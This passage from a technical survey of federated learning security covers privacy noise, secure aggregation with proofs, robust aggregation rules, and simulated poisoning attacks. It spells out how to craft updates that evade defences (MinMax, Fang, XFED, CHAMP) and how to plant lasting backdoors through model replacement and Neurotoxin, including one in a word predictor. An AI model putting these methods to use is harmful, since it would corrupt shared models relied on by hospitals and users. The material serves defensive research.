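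$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This covers a single release, but training releases something at every step, and the noise needed per step grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

The guarantee can protect one patient's record or a hospital's whole contribution. The table compares these two options for one step with *C* = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and includes a phone federation for comparison. The last column gives the typical length of the noise in a model with 10,000 parameters. The true average is never longer than 1.

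| What is protected | What the average covers | Largest change, Δ | Noise per parameter, σ | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's record | 100,000 records at five hospitals | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| One phone's update | 5,000 phones | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| One hospital's update | 5 hospitals | 0.4 | 3.9 | 390 |

Protecting a single patient's record has little effect on the result here, but protecting a whole hospital's contribution makes the result useless. Each of the five hospitals makes up a fifth of the average, so noise that hides one hospital's contribution also hides what all five have in common. The noise in the average shrinks in proportion as the number of members grows, so this kind of protection suits large networks of phones better than small groups of hospitals.

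When a guarantee protects only single records, rivals may still learn facts about a hospital, such as a high readmission rate, from patterns across thousands of its records. A patient admitted ten times may have ten records, and the guarantee is weaker for all ten together than for one.

If the server is responsible for adding the noise, a malicious server could leave it out, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. The hospitals can add it instead, but if each of the five adds enough to protect itself on its own, their average contains √5 times as much noise as a trusted server would have added. With secure aggregation, each hospital needs to add only a share of the noise, because the server sees only the total. A hospital that colludes with the server can omit its share, which leaves the others with less protection.

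### Why filtering and secrecy collide

The conflict between secrecy and robustness rests on four premises:

1. A single dishonest update can move a plain sum or average to any value.
2. Robust rules prevent this by comparing updates: Krum needs the distances between them, and the median needs their order.
3. Secure aggregation gives the server nothing but the sum.
4. Very different sets of updates can have the same sum. The updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −29.7 add up to −25, and so do five honest updates of −5.

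The server therefore cannot tell an attack from agreement among the participants. Masking also lets a hospital falsify the total by using masks that don't match its partners'. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result.

The premises still allow some kinds of checks. A secure hardware enclave could inspect the updates for the server, or the hospitals could prove that their updates have certain properties without revealing the updates themselves.

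### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, each participant uses one to show that its update stays within a size limit. It first sends a commitment to each parameter, which hides the value from the server and prevents the participant from changing it later. The server can combine these commitments into a commitment to the sum, which lets it check that the masks cancel. The participant then proves that every value lies in the permitted range.

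RoFL can also limit the length of the whole update by having each participant prove that the squares of its update's values add up to less than some bound. The participant must still prove that each value is small, because in modular arithmetic a large sum can wrap around and count as a small one. Modulo 101, for example, the squares of 10 and 1 add up to 101, which counts as zero.

A size limit reduces an attacker's influence without removing it. Suppose every update must lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The attacker in the running example can no longer send −29.7, and if it sends −1.5, the average is 0.64 instead of −5. Krum and the median both return 1.1, which is closer to the honest average of 1.175. But an honest geriatric hospital keeps its full weight even if its update differs from the others, as long as the update is within the limit. Lycklama and colleagues found that limits stop one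 participant from taking over the model in a single round but are much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare kinds of input.

On a rented cloud machine, RoFL took 5.5 seconds to produce a proof for 8,192 values and 0.57 seconds to check it. The time to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of values, so each hospital would need about eleven minutes per round for a million values. To save time, the server can check a random selection of values, chosen after the participants have committed to them. But if it checks a tenth of the values and the attacker has enlarged only one, it will miss the attack nine times out of ten. Bell and colleagues reject a similar shortcut in another system because changing one or a few values greatly can be enough to corrupt a model.

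*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for participants to check one another's updates. Each participant splits its update, and a proof that it passes the test, into shares for the others, who check them together without seeing the update. The test can be any public rule that can be written using additions and multiplications, so it can check more than the update's size.

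Some of the checkers may lie, but the server can correct for this. If the other four hospitals are checking hospital A's update and one of them is dishonest, only the three honest shares of the verdict will fall on a straight line. All four should, so the server can identify the false one.

EIFFeL then leaves invalid updates out of the sum. A system that can only detect a bad update has to abandon the round, so a single attacker could prevent training. With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit-recognition model to the same accuracy as without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round.

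ACORN reduces the amount of data that participants must exchange. Its proofs use one 256-bit commitment for the whole update, where RoFL needs one for each parameter. Bell and colleagues report that a participant with an ordinary laptop can process 250,000 values in under 80 seconds. They also compared the data each participant exchanges under the different systems:

| System | 100 participants, 10,000 values | 1,000 participants, 262,144 values |
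|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB (extrapolated) | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

EIFFeL looks impractical for a thousand phones because the data it exchanges grow with the square of the number of participants. If that scaling holds for small groups, however, five hospitals training a model with a million parameters would each exchange roughly 24 MB per round, which is manageable for an organisation.

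ACORN-detect abandons the round when it finds an invalid update, while ACORN-robust identifies the participant who sent it and continues without them. Bell and colleagues proved the security of ACORN-robust only against an honest-but-curious server. ACORN-robust also needs more exchanges of messages as the group grows. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needs the same number of exchanges however many participants there are, and the server always obtains the sum of the valid updates.

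None of these systems can detect a dishonestly computed update if it is small. ACORN's proofs assume that the server sends everyone the same model, although Bell and colleagues say that participants could check this by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive.

### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Participants can also compute a robust rule through a joint cryptographic protocol, so that nobody sees the individual updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) does this for Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Lycklama and colleagues had dismissed robust rules as too demanding to compute with general-purpose cryptography. The workload depends heavily on the size of the group. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 10 comparisons for five hospitals and 499,500 for a thousand phones.

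Even when the computation is secret, its result can reveal private information. Krum returns one participant's update unchanged, so computing it in perfect secrecy still reveals one hospital's complete update. The server may not know which hospital sent it, but with five candidates it could guess. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean reveal less because they average several values.

*Giskard* (2026) finds the median by counting. Suppose the updates are again 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −29.7, and the median is known to lie between −2 and 2. The protocol first counts how many values are at most 0. Only one is, and the median is the third-smallest value, so it must be higher than 0. Two values are at most 1 and all five are at most 1.5, so the median is between 1 and 1.5. Further counts narrow the range to 1.1. For each count, every participant secretly answers yes or no, and a check ensures that the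 answer adds either zero or one, so a liar can shift the count by at most one.

Giskard also adds noise to each count for differential privacy. Changing one hospital's value can change a count by one, so with the ε and δ from the table above, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 9.7. That would make a count of five hospitals useless but barely affect a count of ten thousand phones.

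### The price of having both

Noise that protects honest participants also gives attackers cover. Honest updates differ more from one another once each contains its own noise, so a robust rule must tolerate larger deviations. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out the cost. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and required every hospital to protect each of its records from the server and from the other hospitals. Any algorithm that also withstands *f* dishonest participants out of *n* then has an error of at least the order of

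$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{fG^2}{n}$$

Here *d* is the number of parameters, *m* is the number of records each participant holds, and *G*² limits how much honest participants' gradients differ, as ζ² did earlier. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term comes from privacy alone, the last comes from robustness alone, and the middle term is added by requiring both.

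That extra error arises because a robust result has to suit every group of *n* − *f* hospitals that might be the honest ones. It must therefore reflect each hospital's data to some extent, and privacy limits how accurately it can.

Suppose one of five hospitals is dishonest, each hospital has 20,000 records, the model has 1,000 parameters, *G*² is 1 and ε is 0.02, which is within the theorem's limit of about 0.025 for this case. The three terms are then about 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.2. Differences between the hospitals' patients matter far more than privacy in this example, and collecting more records would reduce only the first two terms. With a million parameters, the first term would rise to about 1 and become the largest.

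The middle term is small only with a suitable aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues propose averaging the group of *n* − *f* updates that has the least variation in its most variable direction. They proved that training with this rule can match the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, though only for certain well-behaved losses and not for neural networks in general. The guarantee for the coordinate-wise median multiplies the middle term by *d*, which makes it *f* times as large as the first term. But the better rule soon becomes impractical because it requires checking every possible group. There are five groups for five hospitals with one attacker, and about 17 trillion for 100 participants with ten attackers.

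Much of this conflict between privacy and robustness arises because participants don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite results showing that the two can support each other when the server is trusted and only the finished model needs protection. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents a method that recovers much of the lost accuracy without trusting the server. Each pair of participants shares a secret seed, as in secure aggregation, and uses it to coordinate the noise they add. Accuracy comes close to what a trusted server would achieve, even if dishonest participants collude with the untrusted server.

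Those guarantees protect individual records. To protect a whole hospital, robust rules can need even more noise than averaging. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that if every update is at most *C* long, replacing one honest participant's update can move the result of Krum or the median by 2*C*, however many participants there are. Suppose four hospitals send −1, −1, +1 and +1. If a fifth switches from −1 to +1, the median moves from −1 to +1, while the average moves by 0.4. With the ε and δ used earlier, hiding that change in the median would take noise with a standard deviation of about 19.

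## Simulated attacks that degrade the shared model

The theorems on robust rules bound the damage any attacker could do, but the bounds are loose for a small federation. Researchers simulate whole federations to measure how much damage particular attacks cause. Most of this work concerns untargeted attacks, in which hostile participants try to lower the model's overall accuracy.

### How a simulated federation works

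These simulations usually use a public collection of labelled images, such as MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Researchers divide the training images among simulated participants, make a fixed share of the participants hostile and run hundreds of rounds of training. They then measure the model's accuracy on images held back from training. Both collections have ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

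Splitting the images at random gives every participant similar data. To simulate participants with different data, researchers often draw each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. One participant might then hold mostly images of cats and another mostly images of trucks.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this design for FLPoison, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. They ran every attack against every defence on both image collections, with similar and differing data across participants, and with two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Participants either sent an update after a single local step or trained for longer first, as in federated averaging but with every participant weighted equally. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 4 of the 20 participants were hostile.

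### How the attacks work

Eight of the fifteen attacks tamper with updates to lower accuracy. The simplest need no knowledge of the other participants. In a Gaussian attack, hostile participants send random noise. In sign flipping, they compute an honest gradient *g* and send −λ*g*, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. A larger λ does more harm but makes the update easier to spot.

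"A Little Is Enough" hides the attack within the normal spread of honest updates. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the honest updates' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and all of them send

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

They choose *z* so that some honest participants lie even further out than they do. If those participants and the attackers together form a majority, the median ends up at the attackers' value or beyond it. When honest updates follow a bell curve, the attackers use the largest *z* for which

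$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

Here *n* is the number of participants, *f* is the number of attackers, the half-brackets mean rounding down, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. With 4 attackers among 20 participants, a majority is 11, so the attackers need 7 of the 16 honest participants to lie further out than they do. The right-hand side is then 9/16, and *z* is about 0.16. This shift is tiny, but every attacker applies it to every parameter in every round. With one attacker among five hospitals, *z* is zero, so the formula allows a lone attacker no shift.

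Inner product manipulation exploits a limit of the theorems about robust aggregation rules. The theorems bound how far a rule's result can lie from the honest average, but when that average is small, the result can still point in the opposite direction. The attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average. Suppose four honest hospitals send −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.15, and a fifth sends −0.15. The median of the five is −0.1, so a server that uses the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

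Other attackers search for the most harmful update that a defence will accept. The Fang attack targets a particular aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attackers estimate which way each parameter is about to move and build a model shifted the opposite way by an amount λ. They run Krum on their own models to find a λ at which Krum still selects the harmful one. If no λ works, they add more harmful models to the group, which gives each of them close neighbours and so a better Krum score. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, this search made training take 97 times as long as normal.

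An attacker can use MinMax without knowing the server's rule. It starts from the average honest update and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. This leaves plenty of room in a large model. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, each honest update lies about 1 from the average, and any two lie about 1.41 apart, so the attacker can also move about 1 from the average without standing out. Honest deviations point in random directions and largely cancel, but attackers can all push the same way in every round.

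Attackers can use MinMax and the attacks that use the honest mean without access to everyone's updates, because they can estimate what honest participants would send by first training honestly on their own data.

### Results of the FLPoison benchmark

The table shows the accuracy that remained under each attack, averaged over the defences, training methods and ways of dealing out the data.

| Attack | What hostile participants send | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
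|---|---|---|---|
| None | Honest updates | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian | Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | A reversed gradient | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | The honest mean, slightly shifted | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | A reversed honest average | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang | The worst update that Krum would select | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| MinMax | The worst update within the largest honest distance | 60.3% | 65.7% |
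| MinSum | As MinMax, with a limit on summed squared distances | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest update | 93.7% | 65.5% |

The two crudest attacks were among the three most harmful on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the results are averaged over 17 defences, several of which look only for subtle patterns and let large, crude disturbances through. An attacker who knew that the server used Krum would not choose random noise. A Little Is Enough barely affected CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small values of *z* that its formula produced.

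Differences between participants' data made some attacks far more damaging. When participants sent single-step updates on MNIST, average accuracy under the MinMax attack was 87.2% with similar data and 27.6% with dissimilar data. Varied data push honest updates further apart, which allows MinMax's malicious updates to be further from the honest ones.

The next table includes three defences not yet described. Norm bounding, which needs the least computation of the three, shrinks any update longer than a limit τ to that length, then takes the ordinary average. This is the clipping step from differential privacy without the noise. DnC, short for "divide and conquer", finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops those that lie furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest to the median length and adds some noise. The table shows accuracy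 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the untargeted attacks.

| Defence | Single step, similar data | Single step, differing data | Longer training, similar data | Longer training, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Norm bounding | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
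| Trimmed mean | 62.6% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed from the server's own clean records, remained effective in every column. Those records came from the same distribution as the participants' data, an advantage that a real server might lack. DnC did best with longer training, but for single-step updates on differing data it was hardly better than plain averaging. In that column, Krum and Multi-Krum were worse than no defence.

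Attacks don't fully explain Krum's poor performance, because it also discards all but one update in every round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Krum's accuracy on varied CIFAR-10 data was 46.9% even without an attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of attackers on MNIST from 10% to 48%. As the share rose, accuracy fell by about 35% under Krum and 20% under FLAME, but by only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC. However, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging to combine the updates, whereas Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long. The extra time might not matter for five hospitals that exchange updates a few times an hour.

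### Attackers who adapt, and attackers who never communicate

The attackers in FLPoison follow fixed recipes and don't learn whether the server has accepted their updates. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) designed an attack called CHAMP, in which the attackers do learn this. In their tests, they used it to try to plant a backdoor that would make the model misclassify images with a small white square in one corner. The results therefore concern how well an attacker can evade defences, and accuracy on ordinary images mostly changed little.

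CHAMP's attacker first trains six small models on its own data, three with poisoned records and three without, and trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. Each round, it applies this classifier to the new shared model. The result, *v*, is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the poison got through. The attacker then trains its next update to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{poison}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{distance}}, \qquad \alpha = 1-\bar v$$

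where *v̄* is the average of *v* over recent rounds. The first term rewards planting the backdoor, and the second penalises distance from the previous shared model. If the server has been rejecting the updates, α is close to 1 and the attacker stays near the crowd. Once they start getting through, α falls and the attacker adds more poison.

With one hostile participant among ten, ordinary poisoning succeeded on 3.1% of marked CIFAR-10 images when the server used the Krum defence, while the CHAMP attack succeeded on all of them. Against Multi-Krum, ordinary poisoning succeeded on 1.4% and CHAMP on 83.0%. Across nine defences and two image collections, CHAMP raised the success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. All participants had similar data, which is normally the easiest case for a defence.

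The median resisted better. CHAMP raised the success rate from 18.4% to 29.4% on CIFAR-10 and did not raise it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. McGaughey and colleagues suggest that a rule that treats each parameter separately makes it harder for the attacker to tell what got through. The attack's success also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Against Krum on CIFAR-10, two of the three measures tested gave a 100% success rate, and the third gave 2.5%. An attacker who didn't know the server's rule could choose the wrong measure.

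Many earlier attacks require hostile participants to share data and agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that attacks can work without this coordination. Each XFED attacker computes an honest update, then shifts it by a distance μ in the opposite direction. To choose μ, the attacker takes the median change in each of the shared model's parameters over past rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median). If a parameter's last five changes were 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the median is 0.03, the deviation is 0.01, and the result is 0.07. μ is the length of the vector of these results for all parameters.

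The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, 10 of them hostile, and similar data for everyone.

| Defence | No attack | Under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 16.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Median | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 71.4% |

With plain averaging, the shared model did no better than guessing. It did almost as badly with FLAME, one of the strongest defences in FLPoison. On MNIST, FLAME and four other defences failed even when only 5% of participants were hostile.

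FLTrust again did best, and it still worked with 30% hostile participants. But when Mouri and colleagues tested it on shopping data, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the classes in the server's clean records became less balanced.

### How many participants could an attacker control?

By 2021, attack papers commonly assumed that up to 25% of participants were hostile, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such figures made no sense for phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

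To alter updates, an attacker must break into each phone or buy it, at about $25 apiece. The attacker must also avoid malware scanners and keep the attack code compatible with training software that changes often. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer could reach many more phones, but could probably control the server too.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% a realistic upper limit for participants with poisoned data and 0.01% for participants sending altered updates. They then designed stronger attacks than those in earlier papers and measured accuracy under plain averaging, with no defence:

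| Data | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column doesn't fully support their conclusion that even undefended federated learning is highly robust in practice. One hostile participant in ten thousand lowered handwriting accuracy by ten percentage points, and the same paper describes a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. Their case for defences that need little computation is stronger, because with one in place, even attacks by 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. They recommend norm bounding because it protected the model as well as far more complex rules did.

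Norm bounding helps less as the share of attackers grows. If each update's length is capped at τ and *f* of *n* participants are hostile, their updates can add at most *f*τ/*n* to the length of the average. When 0.1% of participants are hostile, this is a thousandth of τ, too little to matter much against thousands of honest updates. When one hospital in five is hostile, it is a fifth of τ, as much as any honest hospital can contribute.

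Later attacks have tested norm bounding less than one might expect. Neither CHAMP, which tested nine defences, nor XFED included it in its plain form. In FLPoison, where a fifth of the participants were hostile, norm bounding gave partial protection. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack from 57.2% to 65.4%, compared with 71.2% when there was no attack. XFED succeeded against FLAME, which also clips updates, but FLAME's clustering step could have been at fault.

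Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware could spread silently and that, because XFED needs no communication between infected devices, the attacker would not have to run a detectable command network. This removes one of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues listed, but the attacker would still have to infect the phones and keep up with changes to the training software. Mouri and colleagues put the number of devices needed at 200,000 in a federation of a million, and they describe a hypothetical malware campaign without estimating how many participants it would reach. Even the 5% that sufficed on MNIST is 500 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic. The XFED results show that plain averaging fails when many participants are hostile, which Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't deny.

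### Do contracts protect a federation of organisations?

When Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of organisations with 50 participants, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. One reason may be that false records can produce only updates that training can generate. They thought that model poisoning was also unlikely to be a major risk between organisations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

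In a federation of organisations, this claim depends on compromise being rare, because even one compromised member makes up too large a share to support it. Such a federation has at most about a hundred members, so a single hostile one is at least 1% of the total, a hundred times the realistic limit for phones. One compromised member in ten is 10%, as in the CHAMP experiments, and one in five is 20%, the usual share in the XFED experiments.

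A contract can deter a hospital's management from cheating if the other members would find out. But Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves warn that a loss of a few percentage points may go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows how accurate the model could have been. Secure aggregation would make it even harder to trace the loss to one hospital. Contracts do even less to deter an outsider who has broken in or an employee who acts against the hospital's wishes.

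Professional maintenance should make break-ins less likely, but each new member adds another system that attackers could break into. If each of ten organisations independently had a 2% chance of an attacker altering its updates, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be about 18%. The 2% is invented, and estimating the true figure would require records of actual break-ins. The true figure should be lower than an organisation's overall chance of a breach, because an intruder who steals files or demands a ransom may never touch the training software.

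Mouri and colleagues agree that attackers are unlikely to breach several well-guarded organisations and coordinate them. In a group of five, however, a single attacker can degrade the shared model without help from others.

Close relationships between organisations may also help by giving the server's operator reason to trust some participants. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for cases where at least two participants are known to be honest. The server reduces every update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between participants. It then uses the distance between the trusted updates to estimate how close together honest updates should be, and keeps the updates that cluster around the trusted ones. The defence is meant to counter attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. The hospitals could nominate two of their members as trusted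 participants, but a hospital with a good reputation can still have an intruder on its network.

### What simulations leave out

A simulated attack that defeats a defence is strong evidence against that defence under the same conditions. But a defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against one that nobody has tried, as FLAME's collapse under XFED illustrates.

The simulated data are also tidier than hospital records. FLPoison varies how many images of each class a participant holds, but all participants label the same kind of image the same way. Real hospitals may label identical cases differently, so honest and hostile updates may be harder to tell apart in a real federation than the results suggest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to differences in the features and quality of participants' data.

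Simulated attackers usually face no consequences. They can send harmful updates for hundreds of rounds, whereas real hospitals could stop training, investigate a sudden drop in accuracy and expel a member. The researcher also sets the number of hostile participants in advance, so running more simulations cannot measure how often attackers get inside a hospital.

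## Simulated attacks that plant hidden behaviour

Researchers who simulate untargeted attacks measure the damage as lost accuracy on ordinary test data, but this measure misses a backdoor almost entirely. Suppose a combination of codes found in one record in 10,000 triggers a backdoor in the hospitals' model. Even if the model gets all those records wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which would give the hospitals no reason to suspect anything.

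Backdoor experiments therefore report both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A successful attacker keeps both figures high.

Some triggers are marks that the attacker adds to an input, like the white square in the CHAMP experiments. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) concentrated on naturally occurring triggers in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They trained an image classifier to label cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. They also trained a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Ordinary users can set off such a backdoor unknowingly, so the attacker doesn't need to alter their inputs.

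### Replacing the shared model

An attacker could train on mislabelled records and submit the resulting update as other participants do. In a large federation, averaging dilutes that update, and later rounds of training by honest participants soon erase what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced a stronger method, model replacement, in which the attacker scales up its update so that averaging produces the attacker's own model.

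Their server combines updates by the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

Here *n* is the number of participants in the federation, *m* is the number taking part in this round, and η<sub>s</sub> is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the updates move the shared model. If η<sub>s</sub> = *n*/*m*, the server simply adds the average update. The attacker, participant *m*, wants the new shared model to be its own model *X*. It puts *X* in place of *w*<sub>t+1</sub> and solves for its update:

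$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X-w_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X-w_t)$$

This attack uses the same algebra that lets one dishonest participant dictate any average, with two additions. First, the attacker doesn't need to know the other updates, because late in training they point in different directions and largely cancel out. Second, the attacker makes *X* by training the current shared model on a mixture of correct and backdoored examples, so *X* does its ordinary job as well as before.

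Suppose five hospitals have equal weights and the server takes a plain average, so that *n*/η<sub>s</sub> is 5. One parameter is currently 0.50 and must be 0.62 for the backdoor to work. The four honest hospitals send updates of +0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.03.

| What the attacker sends | Sum of the five updates | New value |
|---|---|---|
| +0.12, the difference it wants | +0.11 | 0.522 |
| +0.60, five times that difference | +0.59 | 0.618 |
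| +0.15, because the server caps updates at 0.15 | +0.14 | 0.528 |

The enlarged update moves the parameter 98% of the way to the attacker's value, and the cap cuts this to 23%. If the server weighted hospitals by their number of records, hospital E would have a twentieth of the weight. It would then have to multiply its difference by 20, and a cap would weaken the attack even more.

In simulations with 100 participants and CIFAR-10 images, a single attacker in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, while ordinary accuracy did not change. Data poisoning failed completely under the same conditions. Over repeated rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to reach a 50% success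 rate, while data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many.

The 20% figure is more worrying for small federations. In a federation of five hospitals, a single dishonest hospital makes up 20% of the participants, so it might plant a backdoor using only false records, without ever sending an update that looks too large.

Capping the size of updates helped less than the example suggests, because several attackers can each send the largest update allowed. Some backdoors still worked when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were hostile. Caps and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who takes part in every round, as a hospital would, can also send a malicious update each time, although honest updates will weaken the effect between attempts.

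Krum made the attack easier because it selects a single update instead of averaging them, so the attacker only had to send a backdoored model close to the current one. To get past other filters, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training for anything the filter would flag as abnormal. CHAMP later refined this by adjusting the penalty based on which updates had been accepted.

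Timing also limits the attack. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly because large updates from honest participants overwrote them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, partly because attackers must act when the model has nearly converged. This is an obstacle for an attacker using a phone, but an attacker at a hospital, which takes part in every round, could wait until then.

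### Triggers that honest participants rarely see

A backdoor lasts longer if no honest participant has data that contradict it. In the image experiments, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that green cars were more like the honest participants' pictures. Rare triggers also need smaller updates. Planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" took an update of length 53. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" cut the length to 27, which makes it easier to stay under a cap on update length.

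Later researchers deliberately chose rare inputs as triggers. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases. In one, the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In the other, the attacker labels sevens from a Swedish collection of handwritten digits as ones. The honest participants in these tests have few or no such images, so their training does little to correct the error and their test data are unlikely to reveal it.

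Colluding participants can also divide a trigger between them. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* traces this distributed attack to 2019 work by Xie and colleagues. If the trigger is a pattern with four parts, each of four attackers trains on examples that contain a different part, and the complete pattern later activates the backdoor. Someone who inspected a single attacker's data would find only a fragment of the trigger. The method needs at least two dishonest members, which is a much stronger assumption for a federation of five hospitals than for one with thousands of phones.

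### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

An attacker may lose access before training ends, so its backdoor has to survive later updates from honest participants. Neurotoxin protects the backdoor by storing it in parameters that those participants seldom change. This works because a small number of parameters account for most of the change that honest updates make in any round.

The attacker identifies the parameters of the shared model that changed most in the previous round, for example the top 1%. While training the backdoor, it sets the gradient for those parameters to zero, so the backdoor forms only in the others. If the last round changed four parameters by 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the attacker could avoid the first and expect honest training to leave its changes to the other three mostly intact.

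Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it kept working more than half the time after the attacker left. In a word-prediction test on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and one planted with Neurotoxin lasted 67. The advantage was greatest for the hardest trigger, a single common word, where Neurotoxin extended the lifespan from 32 rounds to 122. With 100 participants per round, only one of them hostile, the lifespan rose from 56 rounds to 154 with Neurotoxin.

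The server capped the size of updates in all these tests, using the tightest cap that did not slow honest training. Shejwalkar and colleagues had recommended this defence after studying mainly untargeted attacks, but Zhang, Panda and colleagues show that it gives much weaker protection against backdoors. In one test, adding a little noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, still three times that of an ordinary backdoor under the same noise.

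A backdoor's durability matters most when training continues for a long time without the attacker. A hospital that took part in the last round could plant its backdoor then, and there would be no later updates from honest participants to weaken it.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations that want a language model for their own field usually take an existing model and train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. To reduce computation, they often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, this can mean training about 17 million.

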